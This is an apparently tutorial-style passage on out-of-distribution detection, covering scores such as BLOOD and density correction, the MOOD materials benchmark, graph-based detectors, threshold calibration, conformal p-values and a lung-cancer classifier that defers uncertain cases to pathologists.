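Suppose an ID input has a log density of −120, of which −100 comes from its background. An OOD input has a simpler background and a log density of −100, of which −60 comes from the background. Density alone wrongly ranks the OOD input higher. Now suppose the background model assigns the same values to the two backgrounds but −45 to the remaining content of each input, for totals of −145 and −105. Subtracting these totals from the original log densities gives scores of 25 for the ID input and 5 for the OOD input, which ranks them correctly.

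Ren and colleagues report that the correction produced significant gains on both image and genomic datasets. It should help most with new classes. If only the background changes, the correction subtracts the evidence of that change, so a user who wants to detect a new style or instrument may be better off without it.

BLOOD, a score from Jelenić and colleagues, had more mixed results when moved from text to images. It measures how sharply a network's features at one layer respond to small changes in those at the previous layer. The researchers expected training to make these responses smoother for ID texts than for OOD texts. The full calculation sums the squared entries of J, the matrix of all the rates of change between two layers. Since J is very large, BLOOD estimates the sum by averaging (wᵀJv)² over random vectors v and w.

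The estimate is correct on average because the random signs cancel the products of different entries and leave the squares. For a matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the sum of squares is 10. If every entry of v and w is randomly 1 or −1, wᵀJv is ±4 or ±2, so its square is equally likely to be 16 or 4, which average 10.

BLOOD needs the network's weights but no training data. On text, the version that uses only the last pair of layers beat MSP in 12 of 16 combinations of dataset and network. It did best on difficult tasks with many classes. It was better than MSP at detecting a new style but worse at detecting new topics.

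For the image tests, Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer and trained two convolutional ResNets from scratch. The table gives some of the results as AUROC in percent. Beans contains photographs of bean leaves. A high BLOOD value marks an OOD input.

| Network | ID data | OOD data | MSP | Energy | BLOOD, last layers | BLOOD, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.12 | 99.55 | 92.45 | 99.37 |
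| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 84.06 | 88.21 | 89.07 | 80.97 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | Beans | 96.02 | 95.81 | 96.53 | 91.68 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 88.92 | 88.23 | 49.99 | 84.00 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Beans | 89.23 | 92.41 | 14.16 | 85.68 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 73.64 | 77.90 | 49.51 | 87.05 |

The last-layer version kept a small advantage on the vision transformer when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data. On the ResNets it had no advantage or did worse, but averaging over all layers restored a clear advantage in some tests with CIFAR-100.

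Jelenić and colleagues attribute this to which layers change most during training. Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer mostly alters its upper layers, so the difference in smoothness appears there, while a ResNet trained from scratch learns more in its lower layers. When they measured the changes layer by layer in the text models, the layers that had changed most tended to show the largest differences in smoothness. The image experiment cannot confirm the explanation, because the transformer was both a different architecture and the only pretrained network. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet would separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. Until then, anyone applying BLOOD to another network has to test which layers to use as well as whether the score works.

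## Moving a score to networks that predict material properties

Materials scientists train neural networks to predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index, so that they need to simulate or synthesise only the most promising candidates. Screening projects look for new compositions and structures, so OOD inputs are routine. These networks output a number instead of choosing a class, so they have no class logits from which to calculate MSP or the energy score.

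### A network with one output

A graph neural network (GNN) treats a crystal as a graph, with atoms as nodes and edges between nearby atoms. Each atom starts with a vector that describes its element. At every layer, the network updates each atom's vector using its neighbours' vectors. It then pools the atom vectors into one feature vector h for the whole crystal, and the last layer turns h into a single number f, the predicted property.

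When a network has only one output, f, the softmax divides exp(f) by itself, so MSP is 100% for every crystal. The energy score becomes T log exp(f/T), which equals f. For a network that predicts refractive index, the energy score would therefore rank a crystal with a predicted index of 3 as more in-distribution than one with a predicted index of 1.5, whatever the training data contained.

Scores based on features can still be computed, but training arranges the features differently. They concentrate in a subspace with one dimension for each number the network predicts, according to *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), whereas a classifier's features gather around one point per class. If the network predicts only one number, the subspace is a line, as *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) explains. In *Deep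 Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found the same pattern below the last layer, so taking features from a slightly earlier layer may not avoid it.

Suppose the features of all ID crystals lie on such a line. If an unfamiliar crystal's features also fall on it, they coincide with those of familiar crystals that have the same predicted value, and no score computed from h can distinguish them. If they fall off the line, detection should be easy, because ViM's residual measures such deviations. The collapse results do not show which happens. The collapse also disappears when training uses no regularisation, so its extent has to be measured for each network.

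### The MOOD benchmark

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 post-hoc detectors on GNNs that predict material properties. Their five tasks come from MatBench, a standard collection of materials datasets:

- refractive index
- shear modulus, or resistance to a change of shape
- bulk modulus, or resistance to compression
- formation energy of perovskites, a family of crystals with the formula ABX3
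- highest vibration frequency of the crystal

The datasets contain 1,265 to 18,928 materials. Yu and colleagues used four graph neural network architectures (ALIGNN, CGCNN, SchNet and DimeNet++), whose feature vectors have 64 to 256 entries.

To create OOD data, they applied 15 rules that each divide a dataset in two. Six rules concern composition, such as whether a material contains a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). Nine concern structure, such as whether the crystal is cubic. The larger group counts as ID and the smaller one as OOD. They trained each network only on ID materials and tested it on equal numbers from both groups. They dropped cases in which the smaller group had fewer than 50 materials, leaving 264 combinations of task, architecture and rule, which they call settings. They trained each network three times with different random seeds.

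The table gives results, in percent, for eight of the detectors. The last row is a supervised classifier, explained below, that no one could use as a detector.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Median AUROC | Settings with AUROC above 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 53.1 | 50.7 | 13.5 |
| LOF | 52.6 | 50.5 | 13.1 |
| Normalising flow (a density model) | 52.0 | 50.3 | 9.0 |
| Mahalanobis, with clusters instead of classes | 51.3 | 50.4 | 8.5 |
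| kNN, k = 20 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 10.4 |
| ViM, residual only | 50.9 | 50.3 | 8.5 |
| Length of the feature vector | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.1 |
| One-class SVM (a boundary around the ID data) | 49.6 | 49.8 | 7.4 |
| Linear probe | 54.3 | 50.0 | 16.4 |

Cosine, the best detector, had a mean AUROC of 53.1%, and every detector's median was within one point of chance. Among the 14 detectors for which Yu and colleagues report FPR95, the lowest average was 92.7%, barely better than the 95% expected by chance.

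The Cosine score is the highest cosine similarity between the input's features and those of any training material. It ranks inputs the same way as kNN on normalised features with k = 1. The mean AUROC fell from 53.1% with one neighbour to 51.2% with 20 and 50.8% with 50, so the best detector's small lead over kNN comes from the choice of k.

### Are the features or the detectors at fault?

A detector can fail because it uses the features badly, or because the features lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD materials. To find out which, Yu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from correct ID and OOD labels, like the "oracle" for image features described earlier. They fitted it on four fifths of the test materials and measured its AUROC on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. If the probe succeeds where the detectors fail, the features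 contain the information and the detectors fail to use it. Yu and colleagues call this a method bottleneck. If the probe fails too, they attribute the failure to the network that produced the features and call it an encoder bottleneck.

Yu and colleagues apply these labels to whole tasks. A task has a method bottleneck if the linear probe's mean AUROC is at least 55% and at least five points above the 15 detectors' average AUROC. It has an encoder bottleneck if the probe's mean AUROC is below 55%.

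| Task | Linear probe | Average of 15 detectors | Cosine | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9 | 52.2 | 56.9 | method |
| Shear modulus | 60.0 | 52.4 | 56.0 | method |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4 | 50.4 | 50.5 | encoder |
| Perovskites | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | encoder |
| Vibration frequency | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.6 | encoder |

A small neural network probe, more flexible than the linear one, gave nearly the same results, so the linear probe's simplicity probably did not cause the failures on the last three tasks.

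The halogen rule gives an example of each kind. With ALIGNN as the network, leaving out all materials that contain a halogen changed the average prediction error as follows:

| Property predicted | Error on ID materials | Error on OOD materials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of shear modulus | 0.0707 | 0.2662 | 3.77 |
| Logarithm of bulk modulus | 0.0604 | 0.0591 | 0.98 |

An error of 0.0707 in the base-10 logarithm means the predicted shear modulus is off by a factor of about 1.18. For the unfamiliar halogen compounds, the factor is 1.85. A detector would be valuable here, and the features contain the information it would need. On the shear modulus and refractive index tasks, the probe's AUROC was often above 90% for the halogen and oxygen rules. Yu and colleagues report that Cosine stayed near 50% to 60% in settings where the probe reached 70% to 100%, so they attribute the failure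 to the detector.

For bulk modulus, the probe could not identify the halogen compounds. In each of the 60 settings, at least one of 100 probes trained on shuffled labels matched or exceeded its AUROC. But the prediction error did not rise on these compounds, so this failure would not have mattered to a user who only wanted warnings of bad predictions.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to physics. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements are present, so the network has to keep that information. Bulk modulus depends mainly on average bond stiffness and density, so the network can discard details of composition and symmetry. This explanation fits refractive index better than shear modulus. They expected structure to matter more than composition for shear modulus, but the halogen and oxygen rules also gave the highest probe results on that task.

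### How much the detectors miss

The method-bottleneck label depends on comparing the probe with the average of all 15 detectors, including the weakest. The probe leads Cosine alone by 3.1 points on refractive index and 4.0 on shear modulus. Both leads are below the five-point cutoff, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks would no longer count as method bottlenecks under this comparison.

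The task averages also combine a few settings with a strong signal and many with none. On shear modulus, the probe beat all 100 shuffled versions in 16 of 60 settings. If the probe and Cosine were both exactly at chance in the other 44, their averages in those 16 would be 87.5% and 72.5%. This rough calculation suggests that Cosine does better in these settings than the 50% to 60% in the paper's description. Over the whole benchmark, Cosine's margin above chance is 72% of the probe's. Part of the remaining gap exists because only the probe has OOD examples to learn from.

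Some detectors also lacked parts that made them work on images. ViM used only its residual, without the energy score. Yu and colleagues combined ReAct with Mahalanobis and ASH with kNN, instead of with an energy score. The Mahalanobis score used clusters in the training features in place of class means. The benchmark also leaves out ensembles of networks and scores that use several layers, although multi-layer scores did best on medical images. It therefore tests only versions of the image detectors that use the last features and no classes.

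### Splits that leave the predictions unharmed

In 111 of the 264 settings, the average error on OOD materials was no higher than on ID materials. In many of the others, the increase was tiny. For example, when Yu and colleagues left out tetragonal crystals, ALIGNN's error on shear modulus rose from 0.0764 to 0.0770. Failing to flag such materials does the user little harm.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, had already found that many such splits are easy. In more than 700 tests, mainly on formation energy, they left one group of materials at a time out of the training data. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 in every test that left out a single space group, a narrow class of crystal symmetry. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.) A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal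 into a non-cubic one, so removing all the cubic crystals still leaves very similar structures in the training data.

They therefore distinguish materials that a rule labels as OOD from materials that lie outside the region the training data cover in the network's feature space. To find the second group, they compressed ALIGNN's features to two dimensions and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. When they left all oxygen compounds out of training, 87% of those compounds fell in low-density regions. R² was close to 0 for that 87% and above 0.9 for the oxygen compounds in well-covered regions. When they left out magnesium compounds, 76% of them were in well-covered regions.

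A density score on GNN features can therefore pick out bad predictions, at least for this property and these larger datasets. The result is not enough to calculate a detector's error rate, because Li, Rubungo and colleagues do not report how many ID materials would fall below the same density threshold.

The MOOD results point the same way. Yu and colleagues measured the error gap as

log10(average OOD error / average ID error)

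In the 153 settings where the OOD error was higher, Cosine's AUROC rose with this gap. The fitted slope was 0.598, so a doubling of the error was associated with an AUROC about 18 points higher, and the gap accounted for 45% of the variation between settings. For Mahalanobis, the slope was 0.309 and the gap accounted for 21% of the variation. Calculating the gap requires the true properties of OOD materials, so users cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work.

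A large rise in error on OOD materials does not guarantee that a score can detect them. In a separate test on refractive index, the OOD materials were chosen for their unusual values of that property. The error rose from 0.463 to 0.685, but kNN's AUROC was 50.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Yu and colleagues also measured how well rejecting the lowest-scoring materials removes the worst predictions. On their scale, 0 means random rejection and 1 means rejecting exactly the worst predictions. The eight detectors they tested averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, and kernel PCA did best. So the scores contain some information about prediction error even when they barely separate the two groups.

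### Inconsistencies in the published errors

The error figures suggest that some splits may not contain the materials their names describe. The paper defines both the benchmark's "cubic" rule and its "high spacegroup" rule as space groups 195 to 230, so they should give the same split. For ALIGNN on bulk modulus, the errors under both rules are identical. On shear modulus, however, the error rises from 0.0678 to 0.1186 under the "cubic" rule and falls from 0.0833 to 0.0811 under the "high spacegroup" rule. The differences between the two rules are far larger than the variation between training runs.

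On the perovskites, the oxygen and nitrogen rules give the same ID and OOD errors to four decimal places for both ALIGNN and CGCNN, although some of the perovskites contain both elements. This suggests that the networks trained on the same materials under both rules, which should have divided the materials differently.

If a mistake had mixed ID and OOD materials at random, the results would resemble those of the three encoder-bottleneck tasks, with the probe at chance and almost equal errors on both groups. The physical explanation may still be right. Yu and colleagues found that the ID and OOD materials in these tasks often differ substantially in composition. This is evidence against random lists of materials, but it does not rule out a mismatch between the lists and the stored features. The data card for *MOOD* lists the row numbers of each split and the true property values stored with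 the features, so anyone can check whether they match.

Until someone does, the evidence that GNN features discard the ID/OOD difference is provisional. The practical warning holds either way, because even on the two tasks where the features do carry a signal, the best detector averaged less than 57%, and users would not know beforehand which shifts it could detect. The results do not establish that image detectors in general fail to transfer to materials, because many of the splits did not harm the predictions and several detectors ran without their logit-based parts.

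### Graphs that do have classes

MOOD differs from the image tests in two ways, since the inputs are graphs and the outputs are not classes. Tests on graphs with classes help separate the effects of these differences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, used GNNs that classify the nodes of a large graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each node gets one logit per class, so MSP and energy can be computed as usual.

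The table gives AUROC in percent for five of their 11 tests. Cora is a citation network, and Amazon is a network of products. GNNSafe is the method Wu, Chen and colleagues propose.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Twitch network | Five other Twitch networks | 33.6 | 51.2 | 55.7 | 66.8 |
| Papers from before 2015 | Papers from after 2017 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 56.9 | 71.1 |
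| Cora | Graph with random links | 70.9 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| Cora, some classes | Cora, other classes | 91.4 | 91.4 | 67.6 | 92.8 |
| Amazon | Graph with random links | 98.3 | 98.5 | 71.7 | 99.6 |

Detection with the plain energy score ranges from chance on Twitch to almost perfect on Amazon. Detection can therefore work on graph data, although having classes does not guarantee it. Energy beat Mahalanobis in 10 of the 11 tests, but it is one of the scores that a network with a single output cannot provide.

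The comparison is not controlled, because classifying one node in a graph is a different task from predicting a property of a whole crystal. A better-controlled test would keep MOOD's crystals, splits and architectures but train the networks to sort materials into classes, such as ranges of shear modulus. Yu and colleagues name classification as an untested case.

GNNSafe improves on plain energy by spreading the scores along the edges of the graph. At each step, a node's new score is

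α × (its own score) + (1 − α) × (the average score of its neighbours)

Wu, Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 and use two steps. If a node has an energy score of 2 and its three neighbours have scores of 8, 9 and 10, its score after one step is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. Spreading scores this way helps when neighbours tend to be ID or OOD together. It raised the AUROC on Cora by 15.8 points when the OOD nodes formed a separate graph with random links, but by only 1.4 points when ID and OOD nodes belonged to the same graph and differed in class.

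Averaging also lets one node's extreme score affect its neighbours' scores. If the node in the example had a fourth neighbour with a score of 73, its own score would rise to 13.5 instead of 5.5. In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trace this weakness to the energy score having no upper limit and to shifts in the level of the logits. They add two terms to the training loss to limit both. For graphs with random links, this lowered FPR95 by 28.4% compared with the best earlier method, without using OOD examples in training.

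Neither method carries over directly to materials screening. Both start from class logits and need links between the inputs they score. Each candidate crystal is a separate graph whose edges join its own atoms, so no edges link one candidate to another.

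## Validating a detector and setting its threshold in a new domain

The best score on one kind of data can be among the worst on another, so anyone installing a detector has to test several scores on their own data. The test needs little computing, because one pass through the network gives both the logits and the features. Most of the work goes into collecting suitable data. The steps are:

1. State which inputs the detector must reject.
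2. Set aside ID data that the classifier did not train on. Use one part to fit the scores, a second to set the threshold and a third to measure the result.
3. Collect near-OOD and far-OOD samples from the domain itself.
4. Compare MSP, a score that uses the level of the logits (MaxLogit or energy) and a score that uses features (kNN or Mahalanobis).
5. If all three fail, train a probe to find out whether the features contain the necessary information.
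6. Report the worst result as well as the mean, then set the threshold.
7. Repeat the test whenever the data or the network changes.

### Deciding what to reject

For the first step, *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes that a detector should accept the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and reject all others, whether they show a new class or a known class with a changed appearance.

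The rule suits users who only want to avoid wrong answers. It requires correct labels for the test inputs, and it favours MSP because it counts ordinary mistakes on ID images as inputs to reject. Changing the classifier also changes which inputs should be rejected. A user who needs to know about every new species or tumour, even when the classifier's label would do no harm, should define OOD by class instead.

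### Splitting the ID data

A random split can make held-out data look more familiar than future data will. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, measured this effect on classifiers of encrypted network traffic. One dataset had 75 recordings, each of a single application. With a random split, traffic from the same recording appeared in both the training and test data, and the classifier's macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) was 0.992. When they put each recording entirely in either the training or the test data, macro-F1 fell to 0.567. Part of the drop occurred because some applications had only one or two recordings, all of which ended up in the test data.

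A second dataset covered a month of traffic on a national network. Separating the data by day or by user made no difference there, but testing only on servers absent from the training data lowered macro-F1 from 0.780 to 0.588.

To find out which separation matters, Sharma and colleagues train a small decision tree to predict the class from one identifier at a time, such as the recording's number. On the first dataset, the tree using only this number had a macro-F1 of 0.983 with the random split and 0.000 when the split kept each recording together. They recommend a split on which no identifier can predict the class. For medical images, the identifiers to try would include patient, scanner and hospital.

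These figures are for classification, but the same leak would distort a detector's threshold. ID images from a recording or patient in the training set are likely to score higher than those from a new one. A threshold based on images from the training recordings or patients would be too high, and the detector would reject too many ID inputs when deployed.

### Collecting OOD samples

Far-OOD samples are usually easy to find. A wildlife camera, for example, will already have taken pictures of vehicles and pictures through a fogged lens. Near-OOD samples are harder to collect, but a developer can create some by removing one known class from the training data, retraining the classifier and treating the removed class as OOD. Retraining is essential because the original network has learned to recognise that class.

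*Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to services on anonymity networks. On Tor, the classifier was somewhat less confident about the service left out of training than about known services, so rejecting low-confidence inputs partly worked. On FreeNet, the two sets of confidence values overlapped almost completely. A test with unrelated traffic as the OOD data could easily have missed this failure.

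The number of samples limits the test's precision. If a detector accepts 30 of 100 OOD images, the standard error of its FPR95 is about 4.6 percentage points, even before allowing for error in the threshold. If it rejects all 50 images of some kind, the true share accepted could still be as high as 6%. Repeated images add less information than independent ones, so ten photographs of the same deer taken within a few seconds are closer to one sample than to ten.

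### Comparing the scores

Suppose the developer of a wildlife classifier has 100 images of each of three kinds of OOD input and gets these invented FPR95 figures, in percent:

| Score | Unlisted species | Fogged lens | Vehicles | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 45 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| MaxLogit | 48 | 36 | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| kNN | 75 | 4 | 2 | 27 | 75 |

kNN has the best mean but accepts three quarters of the unlisted species. MaxLogit looks like the safest choice for general use. Its three-point deficit to MSP on unlisted species is too small to matter with 100 images. If vehicles and fog are the only concern, kNN is clearly better.

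Classification accuracy can't replace this comparison, because it was a poor guide to detection across the 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested. The traffic study also supports this. At the same acceptance rate for known applications, a distance-based score accepted 34% of unknown applications and softmax confidence accepted 61%. Sharma and colleagues had trained the network with extra objectives to separate the known classes, expecting these to help the distance-based score, but removing the objectives improved detection. Detection got worse as the features separated the known classes more widely, with a correlation of −0.88.

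If all the scores fail, a probe like the one in the materials tests helps the developer decide what to try next. If the probe succeeds, another feature score may work, or the developer can train an extra class. If the probe also fails, trying features from an earlier layer or a different network makes more sense.

### Setting the threshold

*Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022) describes the usual rule of setting the threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of known validation samples. With 1,000 ID validation images, the developer uses the 51st-lowest score as the threshold, so the detector rejects the 50 images that score below it.

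The detector will not accept exactly 95% of future ID images, because another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different threshold. The standard error of the acceptance rate is approximately

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0069

or 0.7 percentage points. The true acceptance rate is therefore likely to be between 93.6% and 96.4%. For 10,000 ID images, this means anywhere from about 365 to 635 false alarms. With only 100 images to set the threshold, the standard error is 2.2 points.

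Higher acceptance rates need more data. If the aim is to reject only 1% of ID images and 1,000 images are available, the actual rejection rate is likely to be between 0.4% and 1.6%, so the number of false alarms could vary fourfold.

The threshold should be set on images that were not used to fit the score. A kNN detector, for instance, gives a stored image a distance of zero to itself, so it would score the stored images much higher than new ones. De la Jara and colleagues set the threshold for their Complementary Evidence Guard on a further 1,000 ID images that they had not used to fit the method.

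### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses an input's score as a rank among the scores of n held-out ID images, called the calibration set:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 1,000 calibration scores are at or below an input's score, the input's p-value is 13/1,001, or 1.3%. A detector that rejects inputs with p-values at or below its threshold would reject this one at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%.

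The formula is based on where the new input's score ranks among the calibration scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the lowest 13 is 13/1,001. Ties can only make a false alarm less likely. This reasoning works for any score and any distribution of scores, but it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that the new input could swap places with any calibration image without changing the probabilities.

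With a 5% limit, the chance of rejecting an ID input is at most 5%, averaged over all possible calibration sets. The rate still varies between sets of 1,000 images, with a standard error of 0.7 points. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 images.

A p-value of 1.3% does not mean that the input has a 1.3% chance of being ID. It also doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. If the score were a random number, the p-values would still be valid, but a detector with a 5% threshold would reject 5% of both ID and OOD inputs.

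The guarantee fails if the ID data change. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) tuned the individual detectors' thresholds to reject 5% of harmless traffic. On harmless traffic from a different network, they rejected more than 70%. Flagging this traffic as unfamiliar was correct, but a company that moved such a detector to a second office without recalibrating it would get mostly false alarms.

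### How many alarms are correct

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose the wildlife cameras take 10,000 photographs a month, and the developer uses MaxLogit with a 95% acceptance rate and an FPR95 of 33%. The outcome depends on whether 1% or 10% of the photographs are OOD:

| | 1% OOD | 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD photographs | 100 | 1,000 |
| OOD photographs caught | 67 | 670 |
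| OOD photographs missed | 33 | 330 |
| False alarms (5% of ID photographs) | 495 | 450 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 12% | 60% |

If 1% of 10,000 photographs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of ID photographs, even a detector that catches all 100 OOD photographs will raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms will be correct. A better score at the same acceptance rate can hardly raise that share. For most alarms to be correct, the detector has to reject far fewer ID photographs.

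Suppose that raising the acceptance rate to 99% reduces the number of OOD photographs caught from 67 to 45. False alarms fall from 495 to 99, and 31% of alarms are now correct. Staff check 418 fewer photographs (144 instead of 562), but the detector misses 22 more OOD photographs, which works out to 19 fewer checks for each additional miss. The change is worthwhile if missing an OOD photograph is a smaller loss than the staff time needed for 19 checks. Making this comparison is a better way to choose a threshold than following the convention of accepting 95%.

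To estimate the share of OOD inputs, someone has to examine accepted inputs as well as rejected ones. If 1% of photographs are OOD, about one in 286 of those accepted at the original threshold is OOD, so a random sample of 300 accepted photographs would contain about one OOD photograph. Reliable estimates of such rare misses need much larger samples.

### Comparing detectors at several rejection rates

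In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) compared detectors by the share of all inputs, ID and OOD together, that each rejects. They classified network traffic using the sizes and directions of its first 100 packets. One classifier separated harmless traffic from malware, with a different malware collection as the OOD data. The other recognised eight classes of harmless traffic, with traffic from another collection as the OOD data.

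They tested ODIN and GradBP. GradBP measures how much the network's last layers would change if training continued on the input. A large change indicates that the input is OOD. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | All inputs rejected | OOD caught, ODIN | OOD caught, GradBP | ID rejected, ODIN | ID rejected, GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless or malware | 10 | 31 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
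| Harmless or malware | 30 | 66 | 82 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless or malware | 50 | 75 | 98 | 41 | 33 |
| Eight classes | 10 | 21 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Eight classes | 30 | 70 | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| Eight classes | 50 | 92 | 84 | 39 | 41 |

(The paper calls the share of ID inputs rejected the "FDR", an abbreviation that elsewhere usually means the share of alarms that are wrong.)

At a 10% rejection rate, GradBP and ODIN are equally good on both tasks. At higher rates, GradBP is better on the malware task and ODIN is better on the eight-class task, so a test at a single low rate would have missed both differences.

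Part of the reason is arithmetic. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, the total rejection rate is

π × (share of OOD caught) + (1 − π) × (share of ID rejected)

The malware figures imply that about 26% of the test inputs were OOD. A detector that rejects 10% of inputs can catch at most 10/26, or 38%, of the OOD inputs. ODIN and GradBP were both close to this limit, so neither could have beaten the other by much.

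The third method in the study adds an extra class for OOD inputs. On the malware task, it caught 86% of OOD inputs while rejecting only 2% of ID inputs and 23% of all inputs. ODIN and GradBP both did worse at a 30% rejection rate, and GradBP caught more OOD inputs only when it rejected half of all inputs. However, the extra class had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same OOD collection as the test.

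A rejection rate from such a test does not apply to a network where OOD traffic is rare. If 1% of inputs were OOD, GradBP's threshold for the 50% rate would reject about 34% of all traffic, and nearly all of the rejected inputs would be ID. For a deployment, the two columns for ID inputs are more useful than the total rejection rate.

### Combining several detectors

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) tested combinations of 28 scores. The simplest of its four methods is a majority vote, with ties counting as OOD. The second computes the share of calibration images that score at least as high as the input on every detector, and rejects the input if this share is large. The third does the same with a fitted probability distribution, and the fourth outlines the region that contains most ID combinations of scores.

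They also used three ways of searching for good combinations, which gives 12 results for each test. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| ID data | OOD data | Best single score | Range of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.7 | 90.2–91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 93.3 | 95.6–96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.4 | 80.3–82.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 86.6 | 88.0–90.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.8 | 83.8–88.3 |
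| ImageNet-200 | far | 93.0 | 94.2–95.8 |

Every combination beat the best single score on far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, the gains were small or absent for the CIFAR datasets but reached 4.5 points for ImageNet-200. Combining more than four scores did not improve results further.

These results depend on having suitable OOD examples. Novello and colleagues used half of the images in each OOD collection to choose the combinations and the other half to test them. The best combination changed with the data. For near-OOD images, one search chose kNN and energy on CIFAR-10 but four other scores on CIFAR-100. In a second experiment, they chose combinations using separate outlier images, and many still balanced near-OOD and far-OOD performance better than any single score. But those outliers came from the benchmark's own training collections, and a hospital or factory may have no equivalent.

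A combined detector needs its own threshold. Suppose three detectors each reject 5% of ID inputs, independently. Together they reject 14.3% if any one of them can reject an input, but only 0.7% if at least two must agree. In the intrusion-detection study, combinations designed to catch more attacks raised the false alarm rate above the 5% of the individual detectors.

For the same reason, the lowest of several p-values is not a valid p-value. The remedy is to treat this minimum as a new score and calibrate it on ID data that was not used to fit the individual scores.

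### A cancer classifier that defers to pathologists

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that classifies slides of lung tissue as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. It combines an OOD detector with a rule for leaving uncertain cases to people. The system divides each slide into many small tiles, discards the ambiguous ones, and averages the results for the rest. It also changes the network's layers so that very different inputs keep different features.

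To decide when to defer, the system uses conformal prediction, which applies the idea of ranking to class labels. With 100 calibration patients and a target error rate of 5%, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration patient, subtract the probability of the correct cancer from 1.
2. Sort the 100 results from lowest to highest and take the 96th as the limit.
3. For a new patient, list every cancer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the limit.
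4. If the list contains both cancers, leave the diagnosis to a pathologist.

Suppose the limit is 0.7, so a cancer needs a probability of at least 30% to be listed. A patient with probabilities of 80% and 20% gets one diagnosis, while a patient with 60% and 40% has two cancers listed and goes to a pathologist. For exchangeable patients, the list contains the correct cancer at least 95% of the time.

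In tests on 89 patients, TRUECAM with an Inception-v3 network deferred about 15 patients (17%). Wrong diagnoses fell from 14 with the original network to fewer than four, and accuracy among patients who received a diagnosis rose from 84% to about 95%. Part of this gain came from changing the network and removing ambiguous tiles, which had already raised accuracy to about 90%, or nine errors. Deferral then prevented about five more errors, so roughly ten of the 15 deferred patients would have received the right diagnosis anyway.

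The OOD detector is instead meant to reject slides that do not show lung cancer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on 631 patients with four other cancers. About two thirds had bladder cancer, which can closely resemble lung cancer under the microscope. With Inception-v3, the average MSP of the tiles worked best, with an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 87.6% for the original network.

At one threshold, the detector caught 92.9% of the OOD patients, and 95% of its alarms were correct. But the test had 631 OOD patients and only 189 ID patients. That works out to about 586 correct alarms and 31 false ones, so the detector rejected roughly 16% of the ID patients, who had lung cancer. At the same error rates, if only 1% of a hospital's slides were OOD, about 5% of the alarms would be correct. A threshold that caught 99% of the OOD patients also rejected 39% of the ID patients.

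OOD patients also undermine the conformal guarantee. When they made up half of the test set, the share of patients whose list contained the correct diagnosis fell to 47.8%. A drop to about half of the guaranteed 95% is expected, because neither label can be right for a patient with another cancer. TRUECAM therefore combines the detector with a correction that produces longer lists when the detector is likely to miss more OOD patients. This restored coverage to about 95% but led to more deferrals.

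The study used slides from real patients but did not test how pathologists work with TRUECAM. It therefore measures how many errors the system avoids by deferring, but does not show whether the final diagnoses would be better.

### Recognising failures in use

Several common mistakes have recognisable symptoms:

| Problem | Symptom | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tuned the score on the OOD test images, as in ODIN's original experiments | Errors rise sharply on a new OOD collection | Choose settings on some collections and test on others |
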